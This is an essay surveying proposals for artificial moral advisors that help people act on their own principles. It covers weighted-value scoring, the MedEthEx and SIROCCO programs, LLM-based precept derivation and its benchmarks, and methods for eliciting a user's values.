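# Machines that help people act on their own moral principles

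## What it means to help people by their own moral standards

An artificial moral advisor is a computer system that helps a person with moral decisions. Philosophers have proposed such systems since about 2015, partly as an alternative to using drugs and brain stimulation for moral enhancement. Moral enhancement is any deliberate attempt to make someone morally better in judgement, motive or conduct. Some of the proposed systems would take the user's own moral principles as given and help the user live up to them. Others would argue for particular moral conclusions, or ask the user questions and leave the conclusion open.

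*Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) gives a good everyday example. Flora is at a restaurant with friends, and they have been talking about climate change, animal welfare and diet. She can order the locally sourced roast beef, the chicken (probably from a factory farm), the salmon or the vegan quinoa. She usually orders whatever sounds most appetizing, but today she wants to do the right thing. She cares about animals and the environment, but she has no idea what to order. She doesn't know whether fish feel pain, how the chickens lived, or which dish took the most resources to produce. She has also begun to doubt a more basic assumption she used to hold, that ecosystems matter only for their usefulness.

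Flora has values, meaning that certain things matter to her morally, but these alone don't determine which dish she should choose. A principle, meaning a general standard for judging acts, such as "don't buy meat from factory farms", narrows the choice, though she still needs to know where the chicken came from. Helping her by her own standards requires first knowing what is going wrong, and more than one thing could be.

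### How people fall short by their own lights

*The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes three ways in which people fail to meet their own moral standards. One is that they lack information or misuse it. Someone who wants to recycle an empty cup may not know what the cup is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin end up. People who have the facts may still misuse them. For example, those who fear an outcome tend to overestimate how likely it is.

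People also make judgements that depart from principles they consciously hold. Giubilini and Savulescu give the example of a committed egalitarian whose racist intuitions still distort their judgements. They find the same failing in public policy. Most people think governments should not impose unnecessary quarantines, but a sudden outbreak draws more attention than a familiar disease. Plague outbreaks in Zaire and India in the 1990s led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria, which sicken and kill more people, did not.

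People may also have the facts and judge correctly what is best, yet act against that judgement through weakness of will. Temptation is the usual explanation, but Giubilini and Savulescu add bodily causes. Low blood glucose, for instance, can cause aggression in people who oppose violence in principle.

O'Neill and colleagues start with three things a person might want to improve. First, she may want to act on the moral judgements she has already made. Flora, for example, might conclude that she ought to be a vegetarian and order the roast beef anyway. Second, she may want her judgements about particular cases to fit her core commitments. She could fail at this by falsely believing that local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon, or by feeling more for cows than for chickens when she herself regards that as a bias. Third, she may want to revise her commitments or understand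 them better, as Flora would if she decided that she had been wrong to rank human welfare so far above that of animals.

The two schemes partly overlap. Weakness of will corresponds to the aim of acting on one's judgements. Missing information and wayward judgement both fall under the aim of judging cases by one's commitments, since either can lead a person to misapply values she already has. But the aim of revising one's commitments corresponds to none of the failings Giubilini and Savulescu describe, because they measure failure against the person's own principles and so cannot count the principles themselves as failures. They allow the software to suggest ethical criteria that the user had not thought of, and they hope that users will grow morally as a result, but the standard remains whatever the user selects.

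### Closer to one's values, or better?

O'Neill and colleagues name two things such a system might do. Individual value alignment brings a person's judgements and decisions closer to their own core values. Moral improvement makes those judgements and decisions actually better, which may require changing the values. If a person's values are roughly right, individual value alignment will often bring moral improvement too.

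The egalitarian with racist intuitions is such a person. A system that detects when those intuitions are influencing him brings his judgements into line with his values and makes him a better judge of people. The reverse case is a man who sincerely believes that only members of his own race matter, but who is soft-hearted and brings food to a neighbour of another race when she falls ill. By his own standards, this is a lapse. A system that only aligned him with his core values, and did so perfectly, would help him stop, making him more consistent but morally worse.

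One reason to build for alignment alone is that people disagree about what moral improvement is. As O'Neill and colleagues observe, one person thinks it means more compassion, and another thinks it means more devotion to family or country. People who could never agree on a programme of moral improvement may each have reason to want help with living up to what they already believe. Giubilini and Savulescu add that respecting autonomy is a reason too, since they want to make people better moral judges while respecting their standing to judge for themselves. The advice they envisage is therefore conditional, telling the user that if these are her principles, she ought to go to this restaurant. Such advice can be true even when the principles are terrible, so a defender of the design eventually has to say which principles, if any, the machine should not help people act on.

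### Three designs, and a fourth option

A supportive system takes the user's moral principles as given and helps the user judge and act by them. If Flora has decided to eat less meat, it can check each dish on a menu against that standard. It can also remind her of other things that matter to her when she forgets them. O'Neill and colleagues imagine her visiting her grandmother, who has lovingly grilled a chicken. A useful system might prompt Flora to think about how her grandmother will feel if she refuses it, because Flora has regretted ignoring the cook's feelings on similar occasions.

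An arguing system gives the user reasons meant to persuade them of a particular moral conclusion. For example, it might argue for vegetarianism from premises that Flora already accepts. A system that only set out arguments for each of the diets she is considering would not be an arguing system. Current language models make arguing systems easy to try. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, a 2026 study, used one model with built-in deontological principles, on which some acts are wrong even when they have good results, and another with utilitarian principles, on which an act's effects on welfare determine whether it is right. The study aimed to find out whether talking with such a model changes people's moral inclinations, and whether any change lasts for weeks.

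A questioning system, which writers often call Socratic, tests the user's reasoning by asking questions. The user gives the first answer and decides what to conclude. The philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers have proposed an assistant of this kind. It might ask Flora what she means by "natural", whether she has any evidence that fish feel no pain, or whether two of her claims can both be true.

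In all three designs the machine helps but the person still decides, which Lara and Deckers call "auxiliary enhancement". In what they call "exhaustive enhancement", the machine decides and the person complies, either because a device such as a brain implant steers behaviour directly or because a political system punishes anyone who deviates. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) treats these as two ends of a spectrum. That seems right, because a user who does whatever her machine advisor recommends is close to the exhaustive end, even if the advisor's designers didn't intend that.

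Lara and Deckers make a strong case against letting a machine make people's moral decisions for them. Someone has to choose the moral theory the machine applies, and people don't agree on which one it should be. Lara and Deckers think that offering a Kantian machine to some people and a utilitarian one to others would make matters worse, because people who surrender their judgement to rival machines lose any prospect of reaching agreement. Programmers also make mistakes and hardware breaks down, and a user who merely obeys the machine is poorly placed to notice.

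A defender might reply that a sufficiently capable moral machine would find and correct its own errors. Lara and Deckers answer that no computer can be a moral agent, because computers lack emotional sensitivity and respond only to features that someone has specified in advance. This is the least convincing part of their case. The claim about features specified in advance was contestable when they made it and describes current language models poorly, whatever one thinks about machines and emotion. Their other objections do not depend on this argument.

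One of Lara and Deckers's worries is about moral progress. If people in the nineteenth century had fixed their moral views in a machine and then obeyed it, they would have fixed the common views of the time about slavery and the role of women. Progress depends on dissent, and exhaustive enhancement leaves no role for dissenters. *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023) makes a related objection, that treating the machine as an oracle with the right answers presumes we already know many things that we are still working out. Lara and Deckers's last worry is that people who stop making moral judgements may lose the ability to make them, and with it something that Aristotle thought essential to a good life.

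A supportive system avoids the dispute over moral theories because each user brings her own. It handles the other problems less well. Its software can also be faulty. A user who enters her principles once and never revisits them will make little moral progress, and one who always follows the advice gets little practice.

### Augmented morality

"Augmented morality" is a convenient name for the approach the auxiliary designs share, which is to use machines to strengthen a person's own moral judgement and conduct instead of replacing them. It is not an established term, and writers on the subject prefer related ones. *AI Moral Enhancement* contrasts proposals to "augment" human moral reasoning with proposals to "supplant" it. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Human Moral Intelligence* describes a project by Jana Schaich Borg and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong,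 who want algorithms to process many people's moral judgements as a resource for individuals, with humans remaining "in the loop". The closest term is "moral augmentation", which Miletić (2021) uses in *Human-Artificial Intelligence Symbiosis* for what a child might gain from growing up with an AI companion attuned to the child's moral development. Miletić distinguishes this from moral enhancement, which he says aims to raise human morality above the normal human level.

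The same tool can strengthen a person's moral conduct and replace part of their judgement. Erler and Müller (2023) point out in *AI as IA* that a calculator gets us to the right product without improving our arithmetic. On their usage, such a tool can still augment a person's decisions, but it counts as an enhancement only if it changes how the person functions. If an app screens the menu for Flora and she orders the quinoa, she has acted on her values more successfully than she would have alone, though she may be no better at thinking about food. The app has replaced a small piece of her judgement, perhaps one she is glad to be rid of. Whether that is a loss depends on which parts of moral judgement are worth doing oneself. Those parts probably include deciding how much a grandmother's feelings should count, but not looking up a carbon footprint.

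### What people already ask of chatbots

These questions have become practical because people already take personal and moral decisions to chatbots. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a US survey from May 2026 in which 43% of people who use chatbots said they use them for major decisions. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, examined a large sample of actual conversations from March and April. In about 6% of them, users sought advice on what to do in their own lives. Ethics was one of Anthropic's nine topics for these conversations, but health, careers, relationships and money accounted for 76% of them. Most people who need moral help with a job or a marriage presumably do not describe it as a question about ethics.

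Users often ask a model for a verdict. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, sorted tens of thousands of real prompts by whether the user wanted the model's judgement or help in forming their own. A user who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" wants a judgement, while one who asks what might bear on the fairness of the criticism wants help forming one. When users were trying to understand someone or make a moral judgement, over 90% of their requests were for a verdict, compared with about half when they were choosing what to do. Users who ask for a verdict may not follow it, and prompts alone rarely show what they did next. But *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes long conversations in which the model ruled on users' spending, dating and careers without directing them back to their own values, and users frequently adopted its standards as their own.

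People may want something different when they can compare advisors side by side. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 participants with a questionnaire and showed them three artificial advisors on eight everyday dilemmas. One advisor shared the participant's values and recommended the option those values favoured. Another recommended the same option for reasons the participant cared less about. The third argued from the participant's values to the opposite option, and participants chose to ask it most often, in 40% of selections. This is weaker evidence of open-mindedness than it looks, because the researchers inferred the favoured option from questionnaire scores, and a participant might have preferred the "opposite" one all along. Still, it suggests that people can welcome an advisor that reasons from their values to a conclusion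 that a simple reading of those values would not predict. Participants were warier of letting an advisor act for them. "None of them" made up 12% of answers when they were asked which advisor they would consult on a new task, and 38% when they were asked which one they would allow to act on their behalf.

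## Turning a person's principles into advice on a case

Even with all the facts about the menu, Flora would still have had to relate them to what she cares about. A machine that does this for her needs a procedure, and the simplest one treats her values as quantities.

### Adding up values

Savulescu and Maslen (2015), in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, imagine an AI that would watch for conditions that distort moral decisions, point out the user's biases and advise her according to her own values. It would first show her a long list of values and principles, and she would give each a weight from 0 to 1 for how much it matters to her. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, quotes their sample list, which includes helping others, not harming them, respecting their autonomy, fairness, legality, the environment, family, and keeping promises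 and other commitments. It also includes maximising net utility, which means making sure that an act does more good than harm overall. Someone who cares very strongly about not harming others, a bit about the law and not at all about the environment might enter 1, 0.5 and 0.

When the user faces a decision, the system scores each option on each value, from 1 if the option fully upholds the value to −1 if it fully compromises it. The weights then amplify or diminish the scores. The natural way to do this is with a weighted sum:

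total for an option = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + …

The system recommends the option with the highest total.

Suppose Flora has promised to attend her sister's wedding, which is far away. She can fly, take a slow train and miss part of the wedding, or stay at home. She gives promises a weight of 0.8, benevolence (helping others) 0.6 and the environment 0.3.

| Option | Promises (0.8) | Benevolence (0.6) | Environment (0.3) | Total |
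|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0.86 |
| Slow train | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.76 |
| Stay home | −1 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.80 |

The flight's total is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × (−0.8), or 0.86, and the train's is 0.76, so the system recommends the flight. But Flora may think that a weight of 0.3 understates how much she cares about the climate. If she raises it to 0.5, the flight drops to 0.70, the train rises to 0.84, and the advice changes. If the environment's weight is *w*, the flight scores 1.1 − 0.8*w* and the train 0.64 + 0.4*w*, so the advice changes when *w* is about 0.38. Flora might learn more from that number than from the advice, because she can ask herself whether the environment matters to her about half as much as her promises do.

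It is hard to know where a person's weights should come from, but the scores are just as open to question. *Machine Ethics* argues more generally that programs need rather arbitrary coefficients to combine different kinds of value in a weighted average. For example, a robot looking after a child would have to compare the pleasure of playing with the pleasure of a sweet, and then somehow account for education and health. In Savulescu and Maslen's design, the weights are at least the user's own, but the scores come from the system. If the system had scored the flight's effect on the environment at −0.4 instead of −0.8, raising the weight to 0.5 would not have changed the advice, because the flight would still have won by 0.90 to 0.84.

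Even with perfect scores, a weighted sum misrepresents some ordinary moral views. Flora may think she should never trade a promise to her sister against other goods. The highest weight she can give promises is 1, and the system can still advise her to break one. If keeping a promise would compromise three other values, each with a weight of 0.5, to the degree of −0.8, keeping it scores 1 − 1.2, or −0.2. If breaking it would uphold the same three values to the degree of 0.8, breaking it scores −1 + 1.2, or 0.2, so the system advises her to break it. Allowing weights above 1 would not solve the problem. Because the scores come in degrees, a large enough gain in other values can always outweigh a slight breach of the promise, whatever finite weight the promise has.

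Flora needs a veto, so that the system first removes every option that breaks the promise and adds up scores only for the rest. This is easy to program, but a veto requires a yes or no, where the weighted sum could give the train a score of 0.5. Flora would have to decide whether arriving for the dinner but missing the ceremony breaks a promise to be at the wedding. And if she has made two such promises and they conflict, the veto removes every option.

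Values can also overlap, so the same consideration is counted more than once. The sample list has separate entries for promises, family and benevolence, and Flora's presence at the wedding counts under all three. Suppose she notices the entry for family and gives it a weight of 0.5, and the system scores the flight at 1 and the train at 0.5 on it. The flight now beats the train by 1.36 to 1.01, and the environment's weight would have to reach about 0.59, instead of 0.38, before the train won. The journey and Flora's concern for the climate haven't changed, but she now counts part of what she had already counted again under family. The entry for net utility is a worse case, because an act's good and bad effects include the help and harm it does to people, which have their own entries.

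A designer could merge overlapping entries, but which entries overlap depends on the case. Keeping a promise to a sister is also a way of caring for family, while keeping a promise to a landlord usually isn't. So a list that leads to counting the same consideration twice in the wedding case may work well for a dispute about rent.

### An ideal observer with the user's principles

Giubilini and Savulescu's artificial moral advisor also ranks options by how well they fit criteria that the user supplies. Giubilini and Savulescu explain this kind of advice by comparing the advisor with the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer". On one reading of Firth's theory of what moral statements mean, to say that an act is right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact and is "omnipercipient", meaning that it can hold all those facts in mind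 at once. It is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise like a normal human being.

The artificial advisor keeps some of these traits in a modified form. It favours no person or course of action unless the user tells it to. It has no emotions to distort its assessments, although it might advise the user that compassion, or even anger at an injustice, is the appropriate response. It is consistent in that it always gives the same advice when the criteria, relevant facts and kind of request are the same. As for normality, the advisor isn't a person, but Giubilini and Savulescu point out that a normal person will be using it.

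The important difference from Firth's observer is in which facts the advisor considers. Firth could not limit his observer to the morally relevant facts, because his definition of morality would then have been circular, relying on a prior account of moral relevance. A working program can't take in everything, so it needs some test of relevance. Giubilini and Savulescu base the test on the user's own principles. If the user cares about animals, the advisor finds out how a restaurant's suppliers treat them, and if the user cares about social justice, it finds out whether the restaurant pays its staff properly.

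Firth's observer is "absolute", in that its reactions don't depend on whose principles are in play. The advisor bases its recommendations on the user's own principles, so they take the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this". This conditional "ought" may or may not give anyone a real reason to act, but it is useful because it lets a user who can't accept the conclusion go back and give up a principle.

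Giubilini and Savulescu describe someone who wants to be altruistic in the utilitarian way, as effectively and impartially as possible. The advisor recommends that she give half her income to charity, which strikes her as far more than duty requires. She might decide that giving this much is a duty after all, settle on giving a third, or conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding and that she was never really a utilitarian. Giubilini and Savulescu think such surprises can move a person towards reflective equilibrium, a state in which she has adjusted her principles and her judgements about cases until they agree. This is plausible, as long as the user treats a surprising answer as a reason to think again. She could also conclude, sometimes correctly, that the software is broken.

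The short form of the conditional is incomplete, though. Flora's principles and all the facts about trains and aeroplanes imply that she ought to fly only when combined with further judgements, such as that someone who misses part of a wedding has half kept a promise to be there. The full conditional is that if these are your principles, and if this is how they bear on your options, then you ought to fly. Flora supplied the principles but not the account of how they bear on her options, and she may not have noticed that the advice depended on one.

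Some users can't supply the principles either. Giubilini and Savulescu observe that some people just want to be good Catholics but don't know what that requires in a particular situation. A Catholic expert could enter the criteria for them. The user then adopts a whole body of principles, along with an expert's understanding of how to apply them. Professional ethics works in much the same way, and it is the field where researchers have built programs of this kind.

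### Rules and precedents from the professions

Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, began with a program called Jeremy, after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. The user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure each act would bring each person and how likely this was. Jeremy converted the estimates to numbers, multiplied each amount by its likelihood and added up the results for each act. The program worked, but most ethicists reject the theory behind it because it can justify killing one person to save five if that produces more total pleasure.

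Anderson and colleagues turned instead to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that we have several duties, such as keeping promises and not doing harm, and that a stronger duty can override any of them in a particular case. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger, beyond consulting intuition. Anderson and colleagues thought this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing, since they could always declare the duty on their own side the most important. They wanted to learn a procedure from cases on which experts agree.

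Their medical program, MedEthEx, handles one kind of dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment a health worker has recommended. The health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Three duties apply: nonmaleficence (preventing harm to the patient), beneficence (improving the patient's quality of life) and respect for autonomy. For nonmaleficence and beneficence, each action gets a score from −2 to 2. For autonomy, trying again scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores 2 if the decision is fully the patient's own and 1 if it isn't, for instance because the patient is misinformed or depressed.

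These are the four cases from which MedEthEx learned, with the scores in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy:

| Case | Try again | Accept | Experts' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| On long-standing religious grounds, a patient refuses an antibiotic for an infection that will probably kill him | 2, 2, −1 | −2, −2, 2 | Accept |
| Believing false rumours, a patient refuses a drug that would only ease the symptoms of a passing virus | 0, 1, −1 | 0, −1, 1 | Accept |
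| Convinced that he has no cancer, a patient refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months | 1, 1, −1 | −1, −1, 1 | Try again |
| Apparently out of depression, a patient refuses simple surgery on a facial growth that has blighted his life | 0, 2, −1 | 0, −2, 1 | Try again |

The learning method, inductive logic programming, searches for rules that fit every verdict and never yield its opposite. It found four rules, each setting minimum margins by which one action must outscore the other on each duty. Anderson and colleagues sum them up as a single principle. The health worker should challenge a refusal that isn't fully autonomous if accepting it would violate nonmaleficence at all or would seriously violate beneficence. Otherwise she should accept it. The dilemma has only eighteen possible versions under this scoring, and the principle learned from four of them also gave the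 right answer for the other fourteen.

One of the four rules favours an action whenever it leads on autonomy by at least 3, whatever the other scores are. The only action with such a lead is accepting a fully autonomous refusal. In effect, the rule forbids pressing a patient who has freely and knowingly decided, and so gives autonomy the kind of priority that Flora could not give to her promise.

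Anderson and colleagues say that simply weighting the duties would not have been expressive enough, and their own cases confirm this. Suppose nonmaleficence, beneficence and autonomy have nonnegative weights *n*, *b* and *a*. In the religious case, accepting the refusal scores higher only if 3*a* is greater than 4(*n* + *b*), so *a* must exceed *n* + *b* by more than a third. In the cancer case, trying again scores higher only if *n* + *b* is greater than *a*, so no weights can satisfy both conditions.

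The fault lies partly in the scale, however. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored 10 instead of 2, then weights of 1.2 for nonmaleficence, 0.8 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would give the right verdict in all four cases. So a weighted sum can match the learned rules. But people would think to use 10 only if they had already decided that respect for such a refusal outweighs even the patient's life, which was the moral question at issue.

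MedEthEx learned from the verdicts of the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and of the ethicist on the team, whose views Anderson and colleagues took to reflect a general consensus. A nurse who uses the program answers questions about the patient, but her own view of how far to defer to patients doesn't affect the result. This suits someone who wants to follow the best opinion in her profession, but MedEthEx is not a supportive system in the full sense, since the principles it takes as given are hers only if she happens to share them. The same learning method could be applied to anyone's verdicts, and Giubilini and Savulescu cite work by this group as a model for software that would derive a user's moral rules from her own answers. Such software would need the user's verdicts to be consistent enough to learn from. The experts' verdicts were consistent enough partly because the team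 chose cases on which they agreed.

The history of engineering ethics suggests that applying principles to cases takes work even when they are already written down in a code. The Board of Ethical Review at the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has explained how one code applies to specific circumstances since 1954, and its collection now has more than 650 opinions.

SIROCCO, a program by the computer scientist Bruce McLaren, works from decided engineering cases of this sort. An engineer describes a new situation, and the program retrieves the code provisions and past cases most likely to apply. It stores information about how earlier reviewers connected each provision to particular facts, based on the idea that an abstract provision gets much of its meaning from the cases to which people have applied it. In tests, SIROCCO predicted the relevant provisions and cases better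 than a version without this information or a program that simply searched the full text. Rauch's *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* later introduced a way to convert published ethics opinions into structured cases for both automatic retrieval and human deliberation. Evaluators with engineering training found each of its five ways of presenting a case helpful.

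SIROCCO makes no recommendation, so the engineer must decide whether her situation is like the one from decades ago and which differences matter. It gives less help than MedEthEx but is harder to misuse, because a precedent that doesn't fit is easier to spot than a wrong score inside a calculation. Here too, the principles are the profession's. SIROCCO helps an engineer live up to the code if she regards it as her own, but if she thinks it is far too weak on pollution, the precedents won't help her act on that conviction.

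### From a value to a precept

MedEthEx and SIROCCO each depend on experts who have already worked through cases in one narrow field. Most people face moral questions without that kind of help. For example, someone who asks how to be loyal to a friend who drinks too much has no board of review to consult. A language model can still produce an answer, and researchers have done some work on what a good answer would involve.

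Alessio Galatolo and colleagues, in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, break the task into steps. Given a description of a difficult situation, the model lists possible responses and predicts the likely consequences of each. It then derives a precept for that situation from an abstract value, such as loyalty. Finally, it checks every predicted consequence against every precept, recording 1 if the consequence satisfies the precept and 0 if it contradicts it. The model must explain its reasoning in the last two steps, so that a reader can see how it derived each precept and judged each consequence.

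In one example, a doctor named Lucas learns that a terminally ill patient wants help dying. The value of sanctity gives rise to the precept that Lucas should uphold the sanctity of life. One possible action, helping the patient die, contradicts this precept.

The framework starts from values because Galatolo and colleagues doubt that any precept, even "do not lie", holds in every situation. They see it as an advantage that a value such as fairness is vague enough to mean different things in different places. They describe deriving a precept from a value as *abductive* reasoning, which works backwards from a supposed fact to something that would account for it. For example, the model supposes that a person is being loyal in this situation and infers what conduct would make that true. They describe the other main step, checking a consequence against the precept, as deductive, like checking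 a contract against a rule.

The weighted sum included a score for promises but no account of what the promise required, and this framework fills that gap. Unlike the weighted sum, though, it does not settle conflicts between values. If loyalty yields a precept that favours one action and fairness yields one that favours another, the framework reports both. Galatolo and colleagues intend this, since they want an assistant that lays out the considerations and lets the user decide. They worry that an assistant working from a user's own principles would become an echo chamber, so they would take the values from the "relevant moral authorities" of the population it serves. That is an odd requirement in a pluralistic society, where people disagree about who the authorities are. Still, the procedure would work just as well with a list of values that the user wrote.

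Galatolo and colleagues built a benchmark called AMAeval to test how well models carry out the two reasoning steps. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o models to generate morally difficult scenarios, with actions, consequences and precepts for each. They took the values from moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgement to a few basic concerns such as loyalty and sanctity. The models wrote an argument for each precept, then two opposed arguments about whether a given consequence satisfied the precept, so that the collection would include plausible arguments for wrong answers. Judges from a pool of eight people with graduate-level education or more rated how convincing each derivation of a precept was from 1 to 4, or marked the value as irrelevant to the scenario. They marked each application of a precept as correct or incorrect.

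The benchmark then tested eighteen open models from the Gemma, Llama, Phi and Qwen families. They rated the same arguments as the judges, and the benchmark compared the two sets of ratings. They also wrote their own arguments, which a smaller model trained on the judges' ratings marked as good or bad.

The models did worse at deriving precepts than at applying them. The better evidence comes from the arguments they wrote themselves, where each step was marked good or bad. Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, which had the best overall score, wrote acceptable applications 97% of the time but acceptable derivations only 70%. For the largest Llama model, the figures were 90% and 47%. All but one of the eighteen models showed a gap in this direction. When the models rated existing arguments, they matched the judges on 49% to 71% of the applications and 27% to 42% of the derivations. Those figures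 are harder to compare because the applications had only two possible ratings and the derivations had five, so guessing would do much better on the applications.

The marker agreed with the human judges on only about three-quarters of the arguments in its own test, so a score of 97% means only that an unreliable marker accepted nearly all the arguments. The models are also old, and today's systems are much stronger than any that Galatolo and colleagues tested. They left out closed models and models trained to reason at length before answering. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what a current model can do. The order of the scores may hold up better, because a model that applies a precept is given both ends of the inference, whereas a model that derives one has to supply a missing part, and several different answers might fit.

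Unlike the weighted sum, a language model can judge the same dilemma differently, and for different reasons, when asked twice. It then fails the test of consistency that Giubilini and Savulescu took from Firth. To address this, Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, make the model follow a fixed twenty-step procedure based on reflective equilibrium. A model first gives an intuitive verdict on the dilemma, then looks up relevant ethical principles and compares them with the verdict. If they agree, the system writes up its decision and moves on to the final checks. If they conflict, it looks for alternative judgements, generates counterarguments, and scores the reasons for and against each candidate. If one candidate leads by at least 30 points, the system chooses it. Otherwise, it goes through another round of adjustment. At five of the steps,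 models from five different companies answer independently and one of them combines the answers.

Kim and Ahn ran four versions of this system on twenty dilemmas, with 500 runs for each version. Splitting the procedure among specialised agents that all used one model did not significantly improve the advice's consistency, justification or fit with ethical principles. Adding the other four models helped a little. The average score for justification, for example, rose from 4.66 to 4.79 on a five-point scale, and reached 4.83 when the system could also consult a library of ethical traditions and an archive of its own past cases. However, the same five models both produced the advice and scored it. In an earlier study of the twenty-step procedure, human experts gave it a lower score than models did, 3.85 against 4.25. Kim and Ahn acknowledge this, and they describe the idea that their system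 improves human judgement as an untested hypothesis.

A more basic problem is that the equilibrium the system reaches may not be the user's own. When Giubilini and Savulescu's utilitarian hears that she should give away half her income, she revises her judgements or her principles herself. In Kim and Ahn's system, the starting intuition comes from a language model, and the principles come mostly from encyclopedias of philosophy and a library of fourteen traditions, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. A user can upload her own documents, which might include a statement of her principles. But if the system adjusts the model's first impression until it coheres with the literature, the result is what a well-read advisor might conclude, rather than what follows from the user's own beliefs. To work out the latter, the system would have to start from her verdict on the case and ask her what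 to revise whenever her judgements and principles conflicted.

### What "be fair" leaves open

Suppose a man names fairness as his most important value and asks how he and his two sisters should share the care of their elderly father. Splitting the hours equally would be fair in one sense. In another sense, it would be fair for the sister without a job to do more, or for him to do more because their father paid for his training as a doctor. Choosing between these arrangements takes a further moral judgement about what fairness requires in this family.

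Every method of turning principles into advice requires a judgement about how a principle applies to the case. In the weighted sum, this judgement is part of choosing the scores, because nobody can say whether equal hours uphold fairness to degree 1 or 0.2 without already having a view about what is fair. With a language model, it is part of deriving a precept. The precept that Lucas should uphold the sanctity of life counts against helping his patient to die, but another person who holds life sacred might derive a precept against drawing out a degrading death.

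MedEthEx has the same feature, in a field where experts mostly agree. Anderson and colleagues do not count a patient's decision as fully autonomous if it rests on irrational fears or on values that are likely to change over time. They scored the religious patient's refusal as fully autonomous because his beliefs were long-standing. A doctor who regarded the same beliefs as an irrational fear would enter 1 for autonomy instead of 2, and the program would then advise her to try again to change his mind. She and her colleagues could therefore accept the same rule but disagree about whether to respect the dying man's refusal.

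Adding more rules helps only up to a point. The siblings might agree that each should help according to ability, but they would still have to decide whether a sister with a bad back and a part-time job can do more than a brother with three children. More specific principles leave less to judge. With the rule "don't buy meat from factory farms," Flora can choose from most menus once she knows where the meat came from, but the rule doesn't cover whether to eat the chicken her grandmother serves. A principle precise enough for a machine to apply mechanically tends to cover few of the situations in which a person wants help.

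Giubilini and Savulescu borrow a description of moral expertise from the philosopher Peter Singer. Singer says that someone who wonders whether to eat meat will do better if she knows how much animals can suffer, how farmers rear and slaughter them, and how a vegetarian diet affects human health. She must then combine this evidence with her moral views. Giubilini and Savulescu think that software could do all of this better than a human expert. They are surely right about gathering the evidence, but it is less clear that software could better combine it with someone's moral views, because that step requires the judgement about fairness or autonomy. *Limitations of Computational Morality* objects that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise exists and that a machine could have it, and that this assumption still needs examining in light of debates about moral knowledge.

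A supportive system could at least show the user the judgement it made. Flora's advisor could tell her that it treated missing the ceremony as half a broken promise, and she could reply that her sister cares only about the ceremony. The written reasoning that Galatolo and colleagues require would make such corrections possible, and a user who made them would be supplying the judgement that most needs to come from her. But this would not help with every user. Klincewicz imagines John, a white American who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and decides not to report it. John sincerely gives fairness and benevolence the highest possible weight, but he thinks that in some situations Chinese people do not count. If the system applies fairness as John understands it, it will have no reason to recommend reporting the officer. To find a reason, it would have to apply fairness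 as most other people understand it, and it would then no longer be taking John's principles as given.

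## Finding out what a person's principles are

Klincewicz's John cares a great deal about fairness, but only among the people he thinks count. A system that relied on what he says would wrongly classify him as fair-minded, and one that relied on his failure to report the police officer would wrongly infer that he hardly cares about fairness.

A supportive system needs a way to learn what its user believes. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that it could survey her about her priorities or her judgments about particular cases, ask further questions to fill the gaps, observe her choices, compare her with other people, or learn from her corrections to its advice. Language models have since made two more methods practical. A designer can train a model on what the user has written, or have it talk with her about her views.

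### Asking and observing

A list of values with weights records what a person will endorse in the abstract, when she doesn't have to give anything up for it. She can give every value a high weight, and few people would admit to giving fairness a weight of 0.2. The designer also chooses which values are on the list, so a user who hates waste may find no entry for it.

Asking Flora about particular cases gets closer to how she actually judges, but her verdicts don't show her reasons. If she says it would be wrong to refuse her grandmother's chicken, she may be thinking of gratitude, family or the wasted food. The system would need many more verdicts to tell which. Some of her verdicts might also come from the biases she wants help with.

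Comparing pairs of options forces her to make the trade-offs that a list lets her avoid. Researchers often analyse such choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

log (chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = weight 1 × (A's score 1 − B's score 1) + weight 2 × (A's score 2 − B's score 2) + …

One method runs the weighted sum in reverse, starting with a person's choices and finding the weights that fit them best. It will produce weights for anyone, including people who don't think in weights.

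Observing behaviour makes it harder for people to flatter themselves, but behaviour also depends on prices, habits and what is available. Someone who buys eggs from caged hens may not care about hens, or may live near only one shop. Comparing her with other people adds more guesswork. If most people who shop as she does think divorce is wrong, the system may infer that she does too.

### Learning from lapses

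In Savulescu and Maslen's design, as Klincewicz describes it, the system can adjust a user's weights to reflect what she does. If her actions put the law ahead of fairness, it changes the weights to match.

Suppose Flora has settled on a weight of 0.5 for the environment, so the system recommends the slow train to her sister's wedding. She is tired and flies instead. With everything else unchanged, the system would recommend flying only if the environment's weight were below about 0.38. A system that matched its weights to her conduct would therefore lower the weight below that level and recommend flying the next time she faced the same choice. She wanted help acting on her concern for the climate, but the system would have lowered her standard because she once failed to meet it.

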